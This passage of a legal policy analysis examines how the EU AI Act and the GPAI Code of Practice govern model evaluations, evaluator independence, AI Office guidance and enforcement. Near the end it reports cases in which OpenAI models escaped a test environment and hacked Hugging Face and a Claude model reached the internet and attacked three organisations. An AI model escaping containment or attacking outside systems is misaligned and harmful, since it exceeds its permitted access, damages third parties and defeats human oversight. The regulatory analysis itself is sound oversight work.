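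This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but the reference model need not have been tested externally. Any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model exempted this way can apparently become the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scored 1% higher than its predecessor, the last would score about 10% higher than the first, and the provider might have treated every step as harmless. The chapter requires a safety margin for measurement errors, which reduces this problem but does not clearly prevent it.

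The other exemption is for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can do this work, a provider may well search in good faith and find nobody. But a provider could also discourage applicants by offering poor conditions, and the AI Office would have to use the provider's written justification to tell the two cases apart.

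After release, providers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### What happened to external evaluation in the drafting

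External evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the Code. When the third draft appeared, Slaughter and May noted that industry bodies were complaining of "burdensome" external risk assessments. They could point to the Act's preamble, which allows internal or external testing, and some lawyers later argued that the Code goes further than the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, by contrast, thought the third draft had considerably diluted the first draft's safeguards, but welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for providers to excuse themselves from external assessment.

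The third draft contained a separate commitment on external assessment. Signatories would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release, unless the model was sufficiently safe. After release, they would help outsiders carry out exploratory assessments.

The final text keeps external testing before release, an exemption for safe models, and access for outsiders afterwards. The requirement has moved from its own commitment to an appendix, but this makes little practical difference because signatories have to follow the appendix too.

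The change in scope matters more. The final text requires external *model evaluations* rather than external assessments of systemic risk. Someone assessing the risk as a whole could ask whether the provider had considered the right attackers, set its limits in the right place and drawn the right conclusion from the tests. An external model evaluator may only find out what the model does. The provider can still ask outsiders about the larger questions, though it does not have to, and it must tell the AI Office whether their input influenced the decision to release the model.

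The industry did not get rid of mandatory external testing, but the final commitment is narrower than the draft's. Under it, the company that wants to sell the model makes the judgements that are hardest to check by experiment.

### From test results to a decision

A model that would be dangerous on its own may be acceptable with good safeguards. The chapter therefore requires providers to test the safeguards too, and to test them more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on them. If a provider argues that its model has too little knowledge of biology to be dangerous, the tests of that knowledge matter most. If the provider admits that the model has enough knowledge but relies on a filter to block dangerous answers, its testers have to attack the filter, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

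The provider then compares the results with limits it has set in advance. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For example, a model might reach one tier when it can give a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The provider must say what safeguards each tier requires and explain why its system keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or the safeguards may fail.

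If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. But the provider writes the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. The chapter sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, no maximum success rate on a dangerous task and no size for the safety margin. A cautious company and a reckless one could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results, and both could claim to have followed the Code if they had justified their criteria well.

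This was perhaps unavoidable in a voluntary text that experts without a political mandate had to finish within months. But it means that companies, rather than the legislator, make the most political choice that Article 55 leaves open, and the AI Office checks their reasons.

Providers do not need the Office's approval to release a model. The Office normally receives the provider's general safety framework, which contains the acceptance criteria, at least a week before a new model reaches the market. The report on the model, with the evaluation results, is due by release. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for release. For their most capable models, providers must generally update the report every six months. They must also update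 it when new evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the old results, so an evaluation that was adequate at release may later become inadequate.

The report must describe how the provider ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show the Office what a test looked like, but they are too few to check the result. If 2% of a model's answers were dangerous, five random samples would include a dangerous one less than 10% of the time, and the Office would need about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The Office may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but the chapter does not define that number.

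## How does the AI Office add detail through guidance?

How thoroughly a provider must test under the Code depends on words like "adequate", "appropriate" and "qualified", most of which the Code does not define. The Commission and its AI Office have begun to clarify them through guidelines, a workshop report, meetings with signatories and a study. None of these requires a vote in Parliament or the Council or consensus in a standards committee, and none binds providers. They differ considerably in who could comment on them and whose opinions they record.

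### The guidelines of July 2025

The Commission published the most formal of these texts, its guidelines on the scope of the obligations for GPAI models, on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, divides the guidelines into four topics: what counts as a GPAI model (which is the purpose of the indicator of 10^23 operations), when a company becomes a provider that places one on the market, which open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, and how the Commission intends to enforce the rules.

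The second topic matters most for evaluation, because many companies adapt models that others have trained. A company takes on a provider's duties only if it modifies a model significantly, which generally means using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company could spend almost 10^25 operations adapting it without becoming its provider. The guidelines therefore determine who has to evaluate a model, but contain little about what makes an evaluation good.

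Their legal basis is Article 96(1) of the Act, which requires the Commission to develop guidelines on the Act's practical implementation. GPAI models are not among the six subjects the article originally listed, but the words "in particular" come before the list, so it is probably not exhaustive.

The European Commission consulted the public on a draft of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in April 2025, then wrote the final text itself. The guidelines are available in all 24 official languages, together with a Communication in which the Commission approved their content. A provider may read the Act differently, as long as it is prepared to defend its reading before the Commission, which will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

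The Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to report how they intend to comply, and its web page on the guidelines lists these reports among the documents that providers should submit. The guidelines suggest that a company could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. A company that declined to sign, such as Meta, may therefore still end up assessing its measures against the Code.

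### Scoring the external evaluators

The Code requires signatories to explain their choice of external evaluators, and the AI Office has to judge whether those evaluators were qualified and independent enough. The Office has been working on a way to do this since the summer of 2026. This work is the clearest case so far of guidance adding to the Code's evaluation rules.

The Office already knew many of the people concerned through its workshops on model evaluation. More than 70 organisations took part in the first in December 2024, according to the European Commission, and a second followed on 28 April 2025. Participants only had to agree in order to join a Network of Evaluators, so membership does not certify quality.

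At the April workshop, network members reviewed third-party evaluations. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission told EU lawmakers these reviews would inform an implementing act on how to conduct model evaluations. This was presumably the act under Article 92(6), which concerns the Commission's own evaluations. The Commission could adopt binding rules for providers' evaluations only through common specifications or common rules, and the conditions for using either power are not met.

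The AI Office chose an informal route for guidance on the evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, gave individuals and organisations nine days to apply for an online workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations of GPAI models, a record of "thought leadership" on evaluating systemic risks, such as prominent white papers, or both. Members of the Network of Evaluators who focus on the topic only had to mention their membership.

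According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 of the 20 organisations the Office selected attended the event on 15 July. The Office proposed there that external evaluators be scored on two sets of criteria, one for qualification and one for independence. A qualified evaluator should know the field in which the risk arises and have the skills to test models for it. An independent evaluator should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

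A provider can have one of these three kinds of influence over an evaluator without the others. A provider's executive might sit on the evaluator's board, which would be managerial influence even if the provider paid the evaluator nothing. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one provider would be under financial influence, even if its board were independent. A provider could also exert operational influence on an evaluator with independent finances and management, by deciding which tests the evaluator may run or how long it may use the model.

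Participants generally received the proposal well but had some questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring works and which criteria should count for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October, 14 weeks after the workshop. The report sets out the Office's "current views", informed by the participants, rather than an agreement among them. Those views may change as the field develops.

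By October, the Office had already held its enforcement powers for eleven weeks. It had sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers that chose evaluators during the summer had to guess what the Office would accept.

The requirement to hire external evaluators comes from the Code. The Commission traces their involvement to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, as specified by the Code, but Article 55 does not mention outside parties. The score would therefore add detail to a duty that providers took on by signing the Code.

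### What a score has to settle

With a score instead of a simple pass or fail, the Office could give more weight to a result from a strong team than to one from a team that barely qualifies. But a scoring system needs a rule for whether strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Suppose evaluators received up to ten points for skill and ten for independence. A team with nine points for skill and three for independence would have the same average as a team with six for both. The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so a minimum for each would fit its wording better than an average.

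Setting the minimum score for independence too high could lead to less independent testing. The Code has an exemption for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, and each organisation that the score excluded would make that exemption easier to use.

Financial independence is particularly hard to score because so much of the money in this field comes from current or former employees of AI companies. Transluce, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is unusually open about this. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of the policy's last update, had carried out no paid evaluations.

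There would be no problem here if only payments from the provider counted, but there might be a serious one if donations from its staff counted too, since the value of those employees' holdings can depend on how the public sees their employer's models. The Commission refers to freedom from *the provider's* influence, which seems to mean the company whose model is being tested. On that reading, an evaluator heavily supported by people at one laboratory could still count as independent when it tested a rival's model. The Act is stricter about the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, who must be independent of every AI provider. The call for the July workshop expressly left out those experts and the scientific panel.

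The evaluators have also tried to regulate themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Among other things, it requires evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman considers this standard far too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. It also cannot deal with the influence a provider gains when an evaluator hopes to be invited back. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in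 AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. For example, one member's chief executive is a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

Such links do not prove that anyone has softened a finding, and people who can test frontier models often learned how at the companies that build them. The concern about repeat invitations is harder to answer, because even an evaluator with no financial ties depends on the provider for access to the next model, and disclosure does not change that. The Code forbids retaliation against outsiders who test a model after its release, but a provider can still choose a different evaluator next time. A public score might help if it gave well-rated evaluators a reputation that providers could not easily ignore.

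That would bring the Office close to accreditation. While the Code was still being drafted, the think tank interface recommended "a clear accreditation scheme" for the Network of Evaluators. It also wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only for providers that had searched for four weeks and found no one. The final Code gives a search period of about the same length, 20 business days, as an example. An accreditation scheme would normally involve an application, a reasoned decision and a way to contest it. Even if the Office used a score only to judge a provider's compliance, the score could damage an evaluator's business without any of these steps, and Chapter V does not regulate evaluators.

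The choice of participants adds to this difficulty. The Office looked for people with experience of evaluating models, and some were bound to come from organisations it would later score. These people know best which qualifications matter in practice, but they also have an interest in criteria that favour established evaluators and keep newcomers out. A public consultation like the one on the guidelines would have given newcomers, and critics such as Bak-Coleman, an easier way to object.

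### Evaluators inside the company

On 27 November 2026, five weeks after publishing its views on scoring, the Office announced another workshop, to be held online in January 2027. It will cover embedded evaluation, in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could see how the provider trains and monitors its models, as well as how a finished model answers questions.

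The idea gained support quickly in the autumn. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, welcomed calls for embedded evaluation from the AI companies themselves, linking to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. More than 100 people initially signed it. The letter asks that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators, that the two have no other significant business with each other, and that no payment depend on the findings. It does not rule out payment for the evaluation itself. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements known.

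The European Commission's *Call for participants* cites this letter as an example, along with a white paper by the research organisation GovAI and a set of principles by Apollo Research, which evaluates models. It then lists questions for discussion, all of them provisional:

- **Qualifications:** Which criteria should apply in addition to the baseline from the July workshop? How can evaluators get credit for confidential work? Should there be public tiers of qualification, and who could grade the evaluators?
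- **Access:** Should evaluators see models that the company uses only internally, training data, monitoring systems and records of incidents? Should a provider warn them before it uses a new training method? How long should they stay, and who settles disputes about the scope of their work?
- **Publication:** What may evaluators publish about their methods, their findings and the access a provider refused them? On what grounds may a provider delay or redact a report, and must the report show whether the missing material affects its conclusions?

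The question about grading suggests the AI Office as a grader. In October, the Office had described scoring evaluators as its own objective. At least for embedded evaluators, it apparently has not decided whether to do the grading itself or whether to publish the grades.

Embedding makes expertise and independence harder to judge. An evaluator who spends a year with a company's engineers will learn things that a three-week test could not show, but may also come to like them, share their assumptions or hope for a job there. The Office therefore asks about cooling-off periods and about rotating individual evaluators. Bak-Coleman's model for embedded evaluation is the resident inspectors that the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. Those inspectors are public employees, and the plant operators do not choose them. If AI companies select their own embedded evaluators, those evaluators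 will be less independent than the comparison suggests.

Participants in the January workshop will have more influence on the agenda than those in July. Applicants must submit proposals for how to carry out embedded evaluations, and the Office will use the proposals to choose whom to invite. It especially wants to hear from people who have done such evaluations, will soon do so or have published ideas about them. It plans to combine the submissions into one document, which the selected participants can comment on before the workshop. The workshop will also draw on providers' views.

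The call's stated aim is to gather opinions on *state-of-the-art* embedded evaluations, and it announces no new duty. But the Code requires signatories' evaluations before release to be "at least state-of-the-art". If the Office concluded that the best way to assess, say, the loss of control over a model was to embed outsiders in the company, it could argue that signatories already had to do so, without any amendment to the Code. Providers could reply that the Code's drafters required external model evaluations but chose not to require external assessments of a company's whole approach to risk. They could add that the Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, at least when evaluators want to see models that the company never intends to sell. Both replies have some merit, which is a good reason for the Office to make clear whether it is collecting good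 ideas or defining the minimum that signatories must do.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Providers have a more regular channel than evaluators do through the Signatory Taskforce, which has met since January 2026 with the AI Office as chair. According to the European Commission, the signatories set it up to apply the Code coherently, and its rules of procedure and list of members are in a document called the Vademecum. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that any signatory may join and that most have. Companies thus decide for themselves whether to join, by signing the Code and asking to take part, and civil society has no seats.

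In March, the taskforce discussed harmful manipulation and how providers forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier. The Code requires work on both but doesn't prescribe a method for either, so companies can learn from one another's attempts.

The fourth meeting was on 17 July, two days after the workshop on external evaluators. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office explained how information about the real-world use of models could supplement pre-release tests. A test may show that a model can write convincing propaganda, for example, but only information from after its release can show whether people widely use it for that.

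The same meeting dealt with marginal-risk clauses in providers' safety frameworks, in which a provider reserves the right to change its approach to safety if competitors release increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk when the public can already get a similar one elsewhere. This may be true of each company alone, but if all of them reason this way, the least cautious company sets the level of safety for the rest. The AI Office told the signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

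This remark may matter more than anything in the scoring proposal, because the Code lets each provider write its own criteria for acceptable risk, and here the Office began to limit what those criteria may contain. It did so orally, in a meeting with the companies concerned. Nothing in CADE's account suggests that the signatories adopted the Office's view as a common position. Under that view, the provider still decides, at least at first, which circumstances are exceptional.

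### A study on who is responsible for risk

The last of these texts concerns how a company organises its work on risk. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to make specific people responsible for systemic risk, give them enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret this commitment and what providers should do first.

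It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. This measure distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, a company's board oversees how the company handles risk, the managers who develop and release models own the risks, specialists help and monitor those managers, and auditors check that the arrangement works. This division matters for evaluations because even excellent testers may not be able to stop a release if the manager who promised a launch date also decides whether the tests were thorough enough. Commitment 8 also requires resources, including the staff and computing power that testers need for proper elicitation.

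The study interprets the Code much as a lawyer would a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist.

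These methods are a little odd for a voluntary text. Judges who interpret a law by its purpose can rely on a legislature that had the authority to pursue that purpose. The Code's purpose came from independent experts, so signatories might reasonably object if a reading based on it required more than the words they signed.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office regards the checklist as its own interpretation of Commitment 8 or only as expert advice. A provider that organised its risk management around the checklist would want to know. The EU's publications catalogue lists the author as the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office. But the Commission also publishes studies by outside contractors, often with a note that they do not represent its official position.

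## What force does guidance have once the AI Office can fine?

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the powers to look for breaches. It cannot fine a provider merely for ignoring the Code or the AI Office's guidance, because neither is binding. But Article 55 does not define an adequate evaluation, so providers that want to know what the Commission will accept have to consult those texts.

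Suppose the Office writes in its guidance that an evaluator who earns most of their income from one provider is not independent of it. A provider that hires such an evaluator has broken no rule. But the Office can ask for an explanation and, if it is not satisfied with the answer, test the model itself. If those tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can request better safeguards and fine the provider for refusing. The Commission would not have to mention the guidance in its decision to fine, even though the inquiry began with it.

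### What the Commission can do

An inquiry will usually begin with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for documents that the Act requires providers to keep, such as evaluation results, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider for refusal alone, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), or for a misleading answer.

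Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to assess compliance if the provider's information was not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details.

Under this regulation, the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) and access to the computers that host it. The Commission's testers can have as much access as the provider's own employees, or more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

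The regulation contains nothing on test methods, although the reviews by the Network of Evaluators were apparently meant to inform it. The Office will therefore have to choose its methods case by case. If it tested one model for biological risks with a team of virologists and 200 attempts per task, other providers would have good reason to do at least as much. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its methods, so other providers might not learn of them.

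The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and what contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider under evaluation can object to an expert in writing.

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, put safeguards in place against a systemic risk that the Commission's own evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to request compliance does not extend to Article 55, so the Commission apparently cannot use it to make a provider repeat an evaluation simply because the evaluation was poor. It would have to test the model itself and find a serious risk, or fine the provider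 for breaching Article 55 and hope that the fine led it to repeat the evaluation.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings begin. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of an infringement. The Act's articles on supervising GPAI providers do not mention interim measures, so a provider whose model is blocked could argue that the Commission had given itself this power without the legislature's authority.

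Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. That period starts again with each step in the investigation, even a request for information, but normally cannot exceed ten years in total.

### What a fine could cost

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover.

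The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, smaller companies face a maximum fine that is a larger share of their turnover. Under Article 99, which covers AI systems, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower figure, but Article 101 has no such rule for models.

Losing access to the EU market could be worse for the larger provider than the fine. If it made a fifth of its sales there, two months off the market would cost it about €333 million in revenue.

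The Commission must set the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, which gives guidance some legal weight. A provider could hardly claim it had no reason to doubt its evaluator's independence if the Office had published its criteria months earlier. A provider that had followed those criteria would have a good defence against a charge of negligence, even if the evaluation proved inadequate.

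### A signatory and a non-signatory

Alder and Birch are hypothetical providers of the same size. Alder has signed the whole Code and Birch has signed none of it. The Office asks both to show that they tested their latest models adequately for biological risks.

Article 55(2) allows Alder to rely on the Code, and Article 53(4) allows the same for the duties that apply to all GPAI providers, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Alder can point to its safety framework and model report, which the Office should already have. It must show that it kept its commitments, for example that its testers were as skilled as the attackers in its scenarios. The Office can still find the evaluation inadequate, but most of the discussion will be about whether Alder did what it promised.

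Birch has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under both articles, so it must defend its method as well as show that it followed it. It might argue that ten days of testing by an exceptionally strong team revealed more than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example would have. If that is true, Birch may have complied with the Act as fully as Alder.

Part of Birch's extra burden comes from the Act itself, under which Alder "may rely" on the Code but Birch "shall demonstrate" its alternative. If Birch demonstrated nothing, the Commission could argue that this alone was an infringement, whether or not Birch's tests were good. Birch could reply that the duty to evaluate is in Article 55(1), and that the Commission must prove a breach of that duty before fining anyone. The Act's wording somewhat favours the Commission.

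The law also treats the two differently when the Commission sets a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made under a code of practice, but does not specify how. The Commission would presumably reduce Alder's fine if Alder had made a serious effort to keep its commitments. If Alder had knowingly ignored them, the Commission would be unlikely to reduce the fine and might even increase it. Birch has no such commitments, but it can offer to reduce a systemic risk during the inquiry. If the Commission makes that offer binding under Article 93, it must also take that into account when setting the fine.

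Birch's other burdens are practical. The Office will probably expect Birch to compare its methods with the Code's, and because it has no seat in the Signatory Taskforce, Birch may learn later than Alder what the Office thinks of a particular practice.

Signing also has a practical disadvantage. Alder regularly sends the Office reports on its models, whereas Birch can mostly wait for a request. The Office is therefore more likely to notice a weak evaluation at Alder. Breaking a commitment under the Code does not in itself breach the Act, but Alder would lose its easiest way of proving compliance, and the Office might use Alder's reports as evidence against it.

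### Separate powers over AI systems

The Digital Omnibus gave the Office further powers over AI systems that run on their maker's own model, such as many chatbots. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators.

According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to keep data and make its commitments binding. If the Office finds an infringement, it can make the company pay for the investigation. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates or complies. At the top rate, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay about €1.4 million a day, and the total would reach the maximum fine of €300 million after 219 days. Article 101 sets no comparable daily rate for models.

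The Office cannot use these powers to enforce Article 55. It could inspect a company's offices to check whether its chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine. If it doubted the company's tests of the underlying model for biological risks, it could not order the same inspection and would have to use Articles 91 to 93.

In practice, the separation may be less strict. The Office can use what it learns from investigating a system only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but "this Regulation" is the whole AI Act. If inspectors investigating a chatbot found evidence of a poor model evaluation, the Office could apparently use it in a case under Article 55.

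### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement had begun and named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His tasks include supporting the AI Office's work on testing and evaluating models.

The Office also opened channels for reporting infringements. People who work with a model provider can use a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can report its provider. The general complaint tool covers only AI systems, not models. An independent biologist who considered a provider's published tests inadequate could still write to the Office, but none of the new channels is meant for such a complaint.

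On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU.

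The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, so a provider that declined to answer because of the title could be fined.

Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This is stricter than the Act, which requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Code goes further than those articles in some places, most clearly in requiring external evaluators.

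The Commission's public remarks also suggest that it is using the Code to decide what to ask. Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, said in October that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission may ask about external evaluation, which only the Code requires, because the answer helps show how reliable a provider's results are. But even a provider that did not sign the Code now has to explain a lack of external evaluators to a regulator that can fine it.

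The Office has few people to follow up the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said that 38 of the Office's 145 staff work in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. In an earlier parliamentary reply, Virkkunen put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On any of these counts, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

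Such a small team cannot routinely repeat the evaluations of dozens of models, so the Office has to hope that most providers follow its guidance without an investigation. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI and other organisations also urged the Commission to use its powers early, because they expect the first few months to shape the years that follow.

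The Commission also faces political pressure not to impose fines. After it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, US President Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading model providers are American, and if they expect the Commission to back down, they will have less reason to follow its guidance.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

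Two incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 are the first serious test of the AI Office's new powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

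On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

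Whether the exclusion for testing before release applies depends on when each model was released. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market when it escaped, that exclusion would not apply to it. A separate exclusion covers models developed solely for scientific research, but it would be hard to apply to a model that a company intends to sell.

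The Commission might also argue that the agents' attacks on real organisations were testing "in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act. The Act's definition of such testing weakens this argument, because it requires a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its model to break into other organisations' computers.

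A better argument starts from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. That word would have little effect if Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens during development from the Act. The two provisions are consistent if an escape during testing is not itself an infringement, but the provider must consider it in its risk assessment once it sells the model. On this reading, the Commission could examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic drew the right conclusions from the incidents before they released the models concerned, or kept them on the market. It could do little about a model that a company never released.

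The Commission could also face a problem of timing. Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct before 2 August, even though Article 55 already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, for example because OpenAI had still not updated its risk assessment.

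If the lawyers' broader reading of the exclusion is right, the Commission can penalise a provider for evaluating a released model poorly, but not for pre-release testing that endangers outsiders.

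## Does EU law allow the Commission to set these standards?

A provider fined for a poor evaluation could challenge the Commission's authority as well as its findings of fact. EU institutions have only the powers that the Treaties and legislation give them, so a company that had tested its model in-house could dispute the Commission's power to require external evaluators. Whether the Commission has that power depends on the type of act it relies on. The EU's courts review the Commission's binding rules closely but rarely hear direct challenges to its non-binding guidance, which it has used for nearly all its work on evaluation standards.

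### Two kinds of binding act

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the Commission make two kinds of general rule under a law. Under Article 290, the legislature can let the Commission amend or supplement "non-essential elements" of the law by delegated act, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Under Article 291, the legislature can let the Commission adopt implementing acts where a law needs uniform conditions for its application across the Union. Raising the AI Act's computation threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would change the law, so it requires a delegated act. A 50-page limit on a provider's reply only organises how the Commission applies the law, and the Commission set that limit by implementing act.

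The legislature cannot use either route to give away the power to decide the essential elements of a law. The leading case is C-355/10, *Parliament v Council* (2012). The Schengen Borders Code allowed additional measures on border surveillance, and the Council had used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. The Court of Justice annulled the rules. It held that such rules require political choices between conflicting interests and can interfere seriously with fundamental rights, so the legislature must adopt them itself. Judges decide on objective grounds which elements are essential, even if the legislature thought it was delegating a detail.

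Implementing acts are more limited. In C-65/13, *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court held that they may not amend or supplement a law, even in its non-essential elements. They may only add detail that serves the law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate for applying it uniformly. The Court nevertheless rejected Parliament's challenge to the Commission's rules for EURES, a network of national employment services, because it found that they only added detail. "Adding detail" and "supplementing" are hard to tell apart, and the judgment suggests that the Court often gives the Commission the benefit of the doubt.

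### What the Commission may change by delegated act

The Act gives the Commission four powers to adopt delegated acts on GPAI models, all reproduced in the consolidated text by Osborne Clarke:

- Article 51(3) covers the computation threshold and the benchmarks and indicators for classifying models.
- Article 52(4) covers the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model as posing systemic risk.
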